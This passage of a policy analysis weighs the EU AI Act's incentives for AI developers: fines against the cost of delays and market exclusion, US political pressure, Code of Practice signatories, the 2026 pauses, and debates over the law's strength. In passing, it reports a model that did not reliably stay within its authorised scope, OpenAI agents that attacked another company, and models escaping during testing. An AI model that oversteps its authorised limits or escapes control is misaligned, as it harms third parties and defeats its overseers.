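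Complying can also be expensive if it delays a release. Suppose this developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and loses a quarter of its revenue while its new model is delayed.

| Event | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Largest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million |
| New model four weeks late in the EU | $77 million |
| New model six weeks late everywhere | $577 million |
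| Largest fine under the AI Act | $600 million |
| All its models barred from the EU for a year | $4 billion |

The California penalty is less than half an hour's revenue for such a company. The AI Act's maximum fine is much larger, but it is only slightly more than the cost of a six-week delay worldwide, and the developer might never have to pay it. A company that cared only about money would comply if

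q × L > D

where q is the chance that the Commission acts, L is what the company would then lose, and D is the cost of complying. If complying means a four-week delay in the EU, the chance of the maximum fine would have to be about 13% to make it worthwhile. If the threat is a year's exclusion from the EU market, a 2% chance is enough.

Market restrictions may therefore matter more than fines. Losses from exclusion keep growing until the developer fixes the problem, and in this example they exceed the maximum fine after about eight weeks. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty. A restriction also takes a hosted model off the market, whereas a company can pay a fine and keep selling the model.

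The calculation overstates some of the losses, because a company that sells less also spends less on running its models. It also leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which could matter more than either penalty. The threat of exclusion is weaker against some companies than others. Exclusion would barely affect a developer with few European customers, and it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. If thousands of European firms depend on a model, the developer knows that the Commission would hurt them too by withdrawing it.

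### Pressure from Washington

Politics also affects how likely the Commission is to act. In July, it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology companies. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of severe consequences. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, feared that the US government would also see enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, according to Entrevue's *L’AI Act européen entre en application, entre ambitions et incertitudes*.

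The pressure has not stopped the EU from enforcing its laws against American companies. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of breaching the Digital Services Act by doing too little about scam advertisements, for which it could fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover. But this doesn't show how firmly the Commission would act against an AI developer, which the US government may regard as more important to national security than an advertising business.

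The Meta case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and took 32 months to reach preliminary findings. If a case against an AI developer took that long, the length of tasks the best models can manage would grow 256-fold in the meantime, at the faster of the two growth rates. Interim measures are therefore likely to matter more than the final decision when a model is dangerous.

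### Signatures, summaries and frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

AI companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept commitments made to the US government. The average company earned about half the points. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, although a company with good security may prefer not to describe it publicly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 graded companies on their safety practices, and none received an overall grade above C+.

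Both assessments predate the Act's duties, so they can serve as a baseline. Repeating them with the same scoring would show whether practice has improved since, but not whether the law caused the improvement.

Much of the Code may require little new from the leading companies. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the measures. A passage in a policy document doesn't prove that the company follows it, and CSET judges that the final safety chapter goes far beyond current practice. Even so, companies that had already written similar promises could comply with part of the Code by continuing as before.

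The law could still matter to such a company later, because a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise such as Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

The training summaries are the clearest test of compliance so far, since a company has either published one or not. If Mondaq's count is right, more than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty began. Some may not have been in breach, because older models have a grace period until August 2027. Researchers could count the missing summaries again then. If most of these companies published one soon after the AI Office wrote to them, the request would be a likely cause, because a company that had ignored the duty for a year would have little other reason to publish then.

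### The pauses of 2026

Several developers held back models or paused work in 2026. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

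There is little evidence that the law led OpenAI to pause in August or shelve the release, though the Code requires such conduct from a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable. OpenAI announced the pause six days before the AI Office sent its first requests. Its agents had just attacked another company, which gave it ample reason to pause without any law. It also didn't limit the pause or the shelving to Europe, as a company might if it were worried only about an EU fine.

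Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei never mentioned Europe, although much of what he described had been binding there since August 2025. Amodei also committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with desks at the company, access close to that of its own risk staff and freedom to publish what they find. He presented this as a new commitment, so the Act's duties had probably not produced such close outside scrutiny.

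The law may still have had some influence. A company's lawyers may have advised caution for unpublished reasons, and a developer may find it easier to hold back a model if its rivals have the same duty. Better evidence of this would be an internal document that cites the Act as a reason, or a safeguard that a company added first in Europe.

Google's response to the Digital Markets Act looks more like an effect of the law. According to etailment, Google changed its search results in September, two months after the fines, so that they no longer favoured its other services. Google had an obvious commercial reason not to make this change, which is the kind the law was meant to bring about.

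### Too weak for the frontier, too heavy for Europe

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, argue that the law is too weak. According to AFP, they complain that it doesn't cover research and testing, and that the EU gave up plans to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Act can apply even in the test phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU market. Punto Informatico reports a slightly different account from another official, who told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

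If the second version is right, the critics have a good point, because a duty that begins when a model escapes can require the developer to report the escape but comes too late to require a secure test environment. No court has yet upheld the Commission's broad reading.

Benifei also criticized how the Commission uses its existing powers. He argued in Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza* (2026) that the EU had too often learned of problems from the companies themselves, and that the AI Office must carry out independent evaluations. The record since August partly supports him. The office has asked two rounds of questions but has not yet published results from any evaluation of its own. In late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

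The opposite criticism is that the law burdens Europe's own companies. The best evidence for this is the structure of the fines. The €15 million limit could exceed a start-up's annual turnover, while a very large company would never face a fine of more than 3% of its turnover. The Commission probably wouldn't fine a start-up that much, but the start-up's investors may still worry that it could. Based on published estimates, compliance costs would also take up a larger share of a small developer's budget.

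Other evidence suggests that the rules may not overburden small European companies. Mistral signed the Code, despite its earlier warnings about the law. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents the sort of firms that overregulation might hurt, complained that the EU had done too little about Hugging Face. The AI Office directed its extra questions on systemic risk only to upper-tier providers, most of which are not small European companies.

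According to Entrevue, companies also warn that compliance may make some models arrive in Europe a few weeks later than in other markets. Comparing release dates would reveal any delay, but data protection law or a shortage of chips might also cause one. If the delays are real, they would mainly affect European firms that build products on American models. Mistral, whose models compete with those, might gain a few customers as a result.
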